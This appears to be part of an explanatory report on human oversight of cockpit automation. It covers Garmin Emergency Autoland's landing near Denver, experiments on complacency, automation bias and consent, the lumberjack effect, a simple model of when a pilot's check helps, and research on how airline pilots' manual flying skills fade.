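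The argument justifies tolerating a system that sometimes fails when needed, but not one that takes over unnecessarily. In September 2024, an object hit the windshield of a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas, and Emergency Autoland activated without a command, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024), which lists the pilot as unhurt. AVweb's *Mystery In-Flight Strike Leads To Autoland Activation* adds that the system activated twice and that the pilot landed safely. A pilot can cancel Autoland with one press of the red autopilot button on the control yoke, so a false activation is less dangerous than MCAS was on the 737 MAX, provided the pilot is alert and knows what has happened.

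### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, in a 1984 King Air B200 with no passengers. A workshop had added Emergency Autoland to the aircraft in February 2025. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent began automatically, followed by Emergency Autoland. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

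Both pilots were conscious, and they left the system on. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* reports that Chris Townsley, chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, attributed their decision to cloud and icing conditions over mountains, uncertainty about why the cabin had lost pressure, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

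The crew could do little else without cancelling Emergency Autoland. The system had chosen the airport and runway, and it did not respond to instructions from controllers. The pilots could still speak on the emergency frequency, where another pilot in the area heard a voice, apparently through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. But according to The Air Current, one of the crew said in a recording made by another pilot that they could not use any other frequency. Someone else on the radio added that they would have to cancel Emergency Autoland to switch.

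On the tower frequency, controllers heard only the synthetic voice, which reported "pilot incapacitation". They treated the King Air as an emergency aircraft without a radio, kept other traffic away and cleared it to land on any runway. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* reports that it landed about 36 minutes after takeoff. The two pilots walked away unhurt before the propellers had stopped turning, and controllers expected the airport to stay closed for at least another 30 to 60 minutes.

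Garmin told AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event. The FAA announced an investigation. The NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for one, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. AIN's review of the system six months later mentioned no findings from either agency.

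### Whether the crew chose well

When the aircraft suddenly lost pressure over mountains, Autoland took over first, and the pilots' only major decision was whether to stop it. This arrangement resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The common account is that designers leave such emergencies to pilots.

The best argument for the crew's choice is that people short of oxygen often don't notice their judgement failing, so pilots who have just lost cabin pressure can't be sure they are fit to fly. If a mask had been leaking, a crew who cancelled the system might have lost consciousness with only the ordinary autopilot engaged, as may have happened on Stewart's Learjet. Leaving the system on protected them against their own possible misjudgement. It also spared them from reprogramming the aircraft in ice and cloud while they looked for the cause. The older simulator research on autopilots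 and emergencies gives this some support.

US law also allows the pilot in command to break any rule as far as an emergency requires, and the operator relied on this, but that authority doesn't make the system more reliable. Almost any chance of a successful landing is an improvement when both pilots are incapacitated. When both are alert, the system has to be safer than they are, and it was never tested against that standard for approval. If an alert crew would crash once in 10,000 such emergencies, a system that failed and crashed once in 100 uses would crash a hundred times as often, unless the pilots caught nearly all of its failures.

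The crew was poorly prepared to catch Autoland's failures. The Air Current found that the flight manual supplement describes the system only in outline and does not mention that it won't go around. It was also unclear whether any operator had formal training or procedures for supervising it. The pilots in the 1960s simulator tests often missed quiet failures even though they knew what the equipment was supposed to do.

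Leaving Autoland on during the descent is easy to defend, but the case is weaker for the last few miles. By then the aircraft had left the mountains and was circling near the airport, where the wind was only six knots. Two pilots who were now sure of their oxygen could have cancelled Autoland, spoken to the tower and used the ordinary autopilot. The operator did not say whether they were still in cloud or ice at that point, and either would have strengthened the case for leaving Autoland on.

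This one successful landing adds little to what Garmin's tests had already shown, because even a system that failed once in ten uses would usually succeed.

### Automating the whole job

Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation certification, told The Air Current that it is generally safer to automate every task within a function than only some of them. Specialists call this vertically applied automation. It leaves fewer points at which a person can misread the machine or give it the wrong instruction. Jet engine control is an established example, in which the pilot sets the thrust and a computer manages the fuel without further input. At Strasbourg, by contrast, the crew probably entered a number while the autopilot was in the wrong mode.

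This approach also avoids Bainbridge's objection to having a person check the machine. Because Garmin assumed that the pilot could do nothing, nobody has to stay alert or keep in practice to check it.

Emergency Autoland's weakness is that it can't detect traffic or an obstructed runway, so it depends on controllers, who may know little about it. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper for IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, criticizes the lack of an international standard for how such systems behave or announce themselves. Many controllers aren't required to listen to the emergency frequency, and some can't. A European project on similar systems for single-pilot airliners had not settled who would be responsible for keeping other aircraft clear. In its simulations, German controllers tried closing the runway to other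 traffic when the landing aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and Spanish researchers suggested 50. At 150 knots, those distances would mean closing it for 10 or 20 minutes before each such landing.

Full automation also works only if people don't interfere, and on 20 December the pilots were at the controls. Straub said Garmin designed the system to work when pilots can't act, without stopping them from acting if they can. But The Air Current found that the company spent less time on what conscious pilots would want, such as control of the radio. The engineers of Auto-GCAS, by contrast, expected the pilot to be conscious and spent years learning when pilots would object to the system's interventions.

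Reliable Robotics, which is automating the Cessna Caravan, has chosen to keep a pilot responsible. Because its system is for normal use, the company intends it to meet the full standards for small aircraft and automatic landing. Brandon Suarez, one of its vice presidents, told The Air Current that much of the work goes into the interface, so that a pilot on board or on the ground can understand the aircraft's state and change it. He asks what information and control people need before they can fairly be held accountable. The King Air's crew had full authority to cancel Autoland but little information to help them judge whether they should.

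### One emergency landing in 2,500 aircraft

In October 2026 Garmin announced that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, including nearly 250 that received it after delivery (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). It was available on more than 15 models, from piston aircraft to twin-engined jets. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded real-world activation. That count evidently leaves out the false activations at Austin, which did not lead to an automatic landing.

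There is therefore no recorded case of Emergency Autoland rescuing an incapacitated pilot, which is what regulators approved it to do. This is not surprising, because if 2,500 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year and pilots collapsed at the rate used above, there would be about one case every four or five years. Private pilots may collapse more often than airline pilots, who face stricter medical checks, but cases will still accumulate slowly.

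Conscious pilots may therefore provide much of the evidence. The Air Current compares the system with the parachute on Cirrus light aircraft, which lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. Other pilots criticised some who used the parachute when they might have landed normally, but its use has since become accepted, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. A parachute landing usually damages the aircraft, which discourages pilots from using it lightly, but the King Air flew home the next day, so the next crew in difficulty will have less reason to hesitate before using Autoland.

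## Experiments on monitoring, consent and reliance

When a King Air landed itself near Denver, its pilots watched and were ready to take over. A person in that position makes a flight safer by noticing when the machine is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. Psychologists have tested how well people do this when they watch a machine, act on its warnings or approve its proposals.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

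Aviation researchers use "complacency" to mean checking an automatic system too little because it has usually been right. NASA's incident-reporting system had a category for it by 1976, but the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance appeared in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected faults.

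Participants had to catch the faults that the automatic system missed. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 adults, describes the task in detail. In every ten minutes there were 16 faults, each of which moved the pointer on one of four gauges away from its normal position. For one group, the system caught the same share throughout, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the other group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants had ten seconds to notice a fault the system had missed and press a key.

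People whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose automation stayed constant caught far fewer. In the 1993 study the gap was clear after about 20 minutes. Among people with constant automation, there was no significant difference in detection between those whose system caught 14 faults and those whose system caught 9. If they had matched their trust to the system's reliability, those with the worse system would have checked it more. They seem to have formed an early opinion of the machine and kept it, as the researchers had predicted.

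The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had supervised constant automation improved but still detected fewer faults than the others.

When watching the gauges was their only task, people were very efficient at detecting faults the automation missed, however reliable it was. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from divided attention. People who also had to steer the aircraft and manage fuel neglected the monitoring that the automation seemed to be handling. This is a reason to give one pilot few duties besides monitoring. But each session lasted only half an hour, and the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited suggest that people get worse at watching a quiet display after about that long.

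The automation in these experiments missed at least one fault in eight, making it much less reliable than airliner equipment. Experimenters can hardly avoid this. If a system failed once in 10,000 uses, and 40 people each used it 100 times, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of them saw a failure. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could limit performance even with automation that was more than 99% reliable. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

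In an experiment from the same report, people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then all by hand again. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, and returning to manual control did no measurable harm. This gives some support to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control briefly in every shift. But the benefit shrank with practice, and people reported only a quarter to a half of the automation's small errors.

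### Acting on a false engine-fire warning

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite evidence to the contrary. It can lead to omission errors, in which a pilot does nothing about a problem because no alert appeared, and commission errors, in which a pilot follows an alert or instruction that other instruments contradict.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, looked for both kinds of error in 25 pilots who flew airliners with computerised displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other indications of a fire.

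In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that a message alone was not enough to establish that an engine was on fire. They knew how to check the warning but had not done so. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

Designers let pilots decide whether to shut down an engine. In this experiment, the machine only displayed a message and a person decided what to do, but leaving the decision to a person prevented almost none of the errors.

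The pilots' response was partly reasonable, because a real fire needs quick action and losing one engine of a four-engined aircraft is much less dangerous than letting a fire burn. Aviation Today suggests another explanation, that pilots who have not followed events closely may doubt themselves before they doubt the equipment.

Mosier and colleagues also made some of the pilots accountable for their performance to see whether this would make them more careful, but it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

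Pilots can also learn to ignore a machine's warnings. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students complied less often and did better at the tracking task.

### Approving what the machine proposes

Under management by consent, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine acts only after a person approves. This seems to offer strong protection.

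Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Every descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot could prevent by refusing or changing the machine's proposals.

Some were conflicts between goals, in which the clearance's requirements could not all be met. For example, a controller might tell a crew to be at a certain height and speed by a point too close for them to reach both. Others were conflicts of implementation, in which the clearance made sense but the automation would carry it out wrongly. For example, a flight computer might accept a new altitude but also delete a speed limit that the controller still expected the crew to obey.

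The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at noticing conflicts of implementation, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected. This makes sense, because a pilot waiting for the aircraft to turn will notice if it doesn't, but has no reason to look for a change that nobody requested. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

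Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a doctoral dissertation on the same problem, found that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control. This makes sense, since some of the conflicts were in the controllers' own instructions. Low trust in the automation also went with poor detection, which is more surprising because suspicious pilots might be expected to check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system use it less, and so have a weaker idea of what it is about to do.

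Every descent contained a conflict, which gave the pilots reason to become suspicious, so crews on ordinary flights might miss even more conflicts. Olson and Sarter did not compare consent with letting the automation act on its own. Their results show that approval is an unreliable safeguard, but some pilots caught conflicts that they would have missed without the approval step.

They also suggest that approving a proposal is a weaker check than making the choice. A pilot who dials a cleared altitude into the autopilot has to know the clearance, but a pilot can accept a change the computer has prepared without working out what it will do. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, studied this problem with clearances that arrive as digital messages, which can save pilots from entering them by hand. Skipping that step may also remove a chance to notice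 an error.

### Better on a normal day, worse after a failure

The next question is how well pilots cope when the automation fails and they have to do its job. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others in the group. DOA stands for degree of automation. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two systems. A system counted as more automated if it did more of one stage of a task or took over a later stage, such as deciding what to do as well as analysing the information.

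Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by the results people achieved with them, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings matched exactly, −1 means one was the reverse of the other, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
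|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was therefore associated with better performance while it worked and worse performance after it failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Workload results were less consistent, and in two experiments workload rose sharply with more automation.

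The effect was much stronger in six experiments comparing systems that only supply or analyse information with systems that also choose the action. The correlations were 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but the second figure rests on very few experiments because not all six measured recovery. The researchers attributed the effect to people understanding a situation better when they have to choose an action themselves. They recommended that designers who worry about failures keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. This is some of the best experimental support for reserving decisions for pilots.

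The meta-analysis suggested that each increase in automation adds some risk, so a designer has to decide how much normal performance to give up for a better response to a rare failure. It did not find an ideal compromise, whereas Sheridan's *Automation as alien* (2014), an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, reports that much research points to some intermediate level as best.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested more directly the effect of leaving a decision to the pilot. Participants did a simulated military flying task by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Tracking was least accurate under manual control. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation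 than with full automation, and the paper recommends leaving weapons release to pilots for performance reasons. The faster responses suggest that making the decision kept people more alert, but they don't show that people made good decisions about when to fire.

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students doing simplified tasks, and only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator while a computer system did different amounts of the work. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. More automation did not reduce their workload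 or make them worse at dealing with failures.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation itself. In the simulated failures, a valve in the plant would not close, but the computer system that helped the crew kept working. They also objected that the awareness test asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. Eight crews per condition might have been too few to reveal an effect, and there was no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

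The first objection is strong, but the study is still useful for cockpits if we separate two situations that are both called "anomalies". If an engine fails while the autopilot is working, the nuclear crews' results suggest that the automation need not make the response worse. If the autopilot itself disconnects, as it did on Air France 447, the lumberjack effect is more relevant.

Other failures are harder to classify. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what models of human performance can explain. It uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow definitions. The A320 crash near Strasbourg shows why the definition matters, because the crew urgently needed to intervene even though no equipment had broken.

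Researchers in this field have rarely repeated one another's experiments. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors* (2025) examined papers from a leading journal from 2020 to 2024 and found that about 9% set out to replicate earlier work. About three-quarters of those shared at least one author with the original study. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) says that nobody yet knows whether the lumberjack effect applies to the public using generative AI for all kinds of tasks. Researchers established the effect with people they had trained to do one narrow job.

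### What pilots say they do

*Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft, and found that they had their own ways of avoiding complacency. Many said they deliberately distrusted the automation so that they would keep checking it. One described "treating the automation like a bad copilot" whenever it was changing modes. Others read each mode change aloud, compared the computer's fuel and time estimates with their own, or chose simpler modes that needed more of their attention.

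These pilots were most suspicious when modes changed, and independent evidence supports their suspicion. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, summarises a study in which Vakil and Hansman counted the possible logical paths through the automation of four Boeing types and found the mode transitions extremely complex. In a survey of 93 pilots, nearly all from airlines, respondents identified those same transitions as the troublesome ones. Distrust that focuses on the weakest part of a system is close to what Lee and See meant by specific calibration.

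Bhana found that 85.3% of the pilots flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, and only 6.2% engaged the automation as soon as possible after takeoff. Bhana argues that skilled pilots fly by hand almost without thinking, while reading and interpreting what the automation is doing takes a lot of mental effort. Overloaded pilots may therefore do better to switch the automation off. The simulator results of Vreuls and colleagues suggest the opposite, but their pilots flew on instruments close to the ground, where steering takes much more attention.

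Pilots' descriptions of their own habits are weak evidence of what they do on an ordinary flight. One respondent, who checked other pilots' performance for the airline, wrote that most did not verify the automation against basic instrument readings. Gawron quotes a 2013 finding by a government and industry working group that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and "may be reluctant to intervene". Olson's dissertation gives a reason to doubt that distrust alone makes people better at checking.

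Training can change how much pilots trust automation. Robertson (2010), in *Determining Appropriate Levels of Automation*, analysed 180 questionnaires, mostly from pilots under 25 with fewer than 500 flight hours. Pilots who had followed a training programme based on realistic scenarios agreed more strongly with one statement about trust than those who had not (an average of 4.16 versus 3.52), and rated themselves as more competent. The questionnaire did not compare pilots' trust with how well the automation performed, so it can't show whether the trained pilots' greater trust was better calibrated.

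Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, studied how trust changes within a single flight. The Toronto company Ribbit had fitted a two-seat light aircraft with a system that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, while a safety pilot supervised from on board or from the ground. After about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023, two test pilots and three engineers reviewed the videos and flight data. They estimated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. In the study's model, the pilot takes over when the trust needed exceeds the trust the pilot has.

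The required trust was very low during taxiing, rose during takeoff, settled in cruise and was highest during landing. During takeoff, the test pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. Trust grew slowly in cruise, where the system held the path more precisely and gave a smoother ride than the pilot did. This pattern matches pilots' common experience of wanting to be ready to take control at takeoff and landing.

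Some of that caution came from how the aircraft felt rather than how well the system was flying. A sudden nose-down movement just after takeoff lowered the pilots' trust even when it was safe. In tests that rocked the aircraft to measure its stability, the pilots accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew the system could control the aircraft more precisely. During taxiing, where the risk was low, the test pilot sometimes took over because the system drove too slowly.

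Only five people gave ratings, all of whom had taken part in the tests. They gave them afterwards, with the recordings in front of them. Most of the researchers worked for Ribbit. The study suggests why people want to keep certain decisions, but it does not test whether keeping them makes the flight safer.

### When a human check helps

A pilot who checks a machine can do harm as well as good. The following example uses invented numbers to show when the good outweighs the harm.

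Suppose a machine makes a wrong decision with probability p. The pilot catches a wrong decision with probability c, and wrongly overrules a correct one with probability w. Both kinds of error are equally harmful. Without the pilot, the chance of a harmful error is p. With the pilot, it is the chance that the machine errs and the pilot misses it, plus the chance that the machine is right and the pilot overrules it:

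p(1 − c) + w(1 − p)

The check helps only if this is less than p, which simplifies to:

pc > w(1 − p)

Suppose the pilot catches 90% of the machine's errors (c = 0.9) and wrongly overrules one in 10,000 of its correct decisions (w = 0.0001). The table compares a fairly reliable machine with an extremely reliable one.

| | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| pc | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| w(1 − p) | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |
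| Does the check help? | Yes | No |
| Errors per million decisions, machine alone | 1,000 | 1 |
| Machine errors the pilot misses | 100 | 0.1 |
| Correct decisions the pilot overrules | about 100 | about 100 |
| Errors per million decisions, with the pilot | about 200 | about 100 |

The pilot is equally skilled in both columns. The pilot's check cuts errors by 80% with the less reliable machine, but makes them about a hundred times as common with the more reliable one. This is because the pilot can catch an error only when the machine makes one, but can wrongly overrule the machine whenever it is right. As the machine improves, there are fewer errors to catch but about as many chances to overrule it wrongly. With these values of c and w, the check stops helping when the machine makes fewer than about one error in 9,000 decisions.

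Pilots' skill at checking may change as the machine improves. If they become complacent after long experience of good performance, c, the share of machine errors they catch, will fall. With c at 0.3, the check stops helping once the machine errs less than about once in 3,000 decisions. But pilots who have learned to rely on the machine may also overrule it less often. If w, the rate at which they wrongly overrule it, fell to one in ten million, the check would help even with the more reliable machine, though only slightly, because the pilots would almost never intervene.

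The assumption of equal harm matters even more. Going around by mistake usually wastes a few minutes and some fuel, whereas missing a machine's error near the ground can kill everyone on board. With the more reliable machine and the original values of c and w, the check is still worth having if a missed error does more than about 111 times as much harm as a needless intervention. Designers can therefore make human checks more useful by giving pilots a way to intervene that does little harm if they are wrong. Going around early is usually safe, but disconnecting the autopilot to land by hand in thick fog is not.

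Overruling a correct TCAS command can cause a collision, so it may be about as harmful as following a wrong one. If the 24% of pilots near Boston who went the wrong way had all made a harmful mistake, and pilots caught 90% of wrong commands, letting them judge would help only if more than about one command in five were wrong. Many of those responses were harmless, so the true threshold is lower, but the calculation is consistent with the international rule that pilots must follow the command.

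The right value of p is often hard to find. A pilot's check also has to catch cases in which the equipment works as designed but does the wrong thing. These cases are more common than catastrophic equipment failures, and engineers can't calculate their probability from the reliability of the parts because they also depend on what the crew does. The one-in-a-billion certification limit largely leaves them out, so a designer who used it would conclude that pilots should hardly ever intervene.

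## Whether pilots keep the skills the reserved tasks need

Leaving a task to pilots makes a flight safer only if they can still do it. Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer used. Flying without automation takes several skills, which fade at different rates. Pilots need hand-eye control to move the stick and thrust levers accurately. They must scan the instruments, reading attitude, speed, height and heading often enough to notice a change. They must also work out where the aircraft is, what the route requires next, and whether a strange reading is real or the instrument is faulty.

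In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their control and scanning had lasted well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots fly far more often, but leave much of this work to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether their skills fade in the same way.

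### Steering lasts better than diagnosis

The researchers tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. A second pilot carried out their instructions but offered no advice. The 16 pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and then by hand using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted errors of more than 10 knots or 300 feet, and any in which a course needle reached the end of its scale.

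Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but most of their flying stayed within these limits. During the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot, 11 with the flight director and autothrottle, and 7 with neither, but these differences were not statistically significant. During the climb after an abandoned approach, they missed 12 of 32 speeds with partial automation and 2 with none. The arrival results led the researchers to suspect that pilots might not fully understand the autothrottle when the autopilot is off. The Asiana crew at San Francisco had also been relying on an autothrottle that was not controlling their speed.

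The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer. Fifteen still knew how to tune a beacon, but only one finished without an error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

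The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after switching off the warnings that would normally identify them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed off altitude or heading, or neared a stall | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Speed wrong on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

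Nearly everyone noticed a problem, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. During the speed fault, which resembled the one on Air France 447, fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning four or more times. Those who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar faults.

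About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with full automation, 12% with partial automation and 7% with none. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots keep their thinking skills by following what the automation does. That is plausible, but with only 16 pilots the true first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Alternatively, pilots with weaker skills may lose track of the flight sooner, and their minds may wander as a result.

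The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill any of them had lost. They also warned that hand-eye skills may not last as well in future pilots if airlines or flying schools cut back on teaching those skills.

### Precision and recent practice

Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, so a pilot could become noticeably less precise without failing their test. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) used a stricter test. A European airline chose pilots at random and rostered them for the experiment, because volunteers for such studies tend to be fairly skilled. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to follow the landing beams by hand.

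Licensing standards allow an error of one dot on the instrument's scale. On the glideslope, that is about 0.4 degrees, or roughly 130 feet at a height of 1,000 feet and 27 feet at 200 feet. Seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. Groups this small could differ by that much through chance, but the captains' typical error was also more than twice as large, which is much clearer evidence of a difference.

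*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) extended the comparison to 126 pilots by adding short-haul captains and long-haul first officers. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320, and the long-haul pilots flew the larger A340.

| Group | Pilots | Average landings in past 30 days | Average flight hours | Average years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
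| A320 captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| A340 first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| A340 captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

Fleet was the strongest predictor of precision, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, analysed the same flights in more detail. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, A320 pilots typically strayed 0.12 to 0.15 dots from the centreline, and long-haul A340 pilots 0.24 to 0.28. On average, the long-haul pilots were still well inside the limit.

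The main weakness of this evidence is that every short-haul pilot flew the A320 and every long-haul pilot flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy and less agile. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but aircraft type might still explain some of the gap between the fleets. Comparing pilots within each fleet avoids this problem and shows that experience does little to explain the results. A320 captains had finished flight school an average of 12 years earlier than A320 first officers but landed just as often, and rank made only a minor difference to precision.

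Pilots may not know how much skill they have lost. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 US airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. On a five-point scale where 4 met the licensing standard, their average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns. Yet the pilots had overrated their skill, and 80% had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. This makes it harder to rely on pilots to judge when they need practice, or when they should leave the autopilot on.

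### What regulators ask for

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a notice to airlines from January 2013, reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low, and to make clear when pilots should use the automation instead. It added that pilots on long flights with extra crew get less practice because the landings are divided among more people.

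A second notice, in 2017, advised crews to weigh the likely threats and errors when deciding where to fly by hand (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). In its 2022 recommendations on flight path management, the FAA went further and asked each airline to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. None of these documents is binding.

European regulators are more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revised bulletin, says the American guidance suggests that extensive manual flight is possible in normal operations, and recommends assessing carefully when pilots should practise with passengers aboard. The bulletin isn't mandatory either. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

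The US recent-experience rule bars airline pilots from serving unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that aircraft type in the previous 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. The A340 pilots in the German experiments landed at a rate of about seven to ten times per 90 days, well over that minimum, but were still the less precise group. The rule also requires no practice in navigation or diagnosis, the skills Casner and colleagues found weakest.

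Nuclear regulators ask more of reactor operators than aviation regulators ask of pilots. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license, and pass an operating test every year. Airline pilots also take regular simulator checks, but these do not necessarily test how they fly without automation.

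### How often pilots fly by hand

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) concluded that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support this. A single percentage would be of little use anyway. If pilots flew the other 10% by hand, they would get 12 minutes of practice on a two-hour flight and 72 minutes on a twelve-hour flight, which is far more than a long-haul crew normally gets.

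The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged it allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend on manual skills. A pilot who carried out checks for the FAA said that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

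The FAA accepted a recommendation to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training in manual flying, and cited its 2013 training rule. That rule gave airlines until 2019 to add manually flown departures and arrivals, stall recovery and loss of reliable airspeed to simulator training. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew this would be enough, and left the recommendation open.

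Some evidence suggests that airlines still lack this information. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade article, reports training specialist Sunjoo Advani's survey of managers at just over 20 airlines. About 30% said they had limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. Every European airline that answered said it trained manual flying both in simulators and in service, which appears to conflict with EASA's description of European policies. The sample may have favoured airlines that already took the subject seriously.

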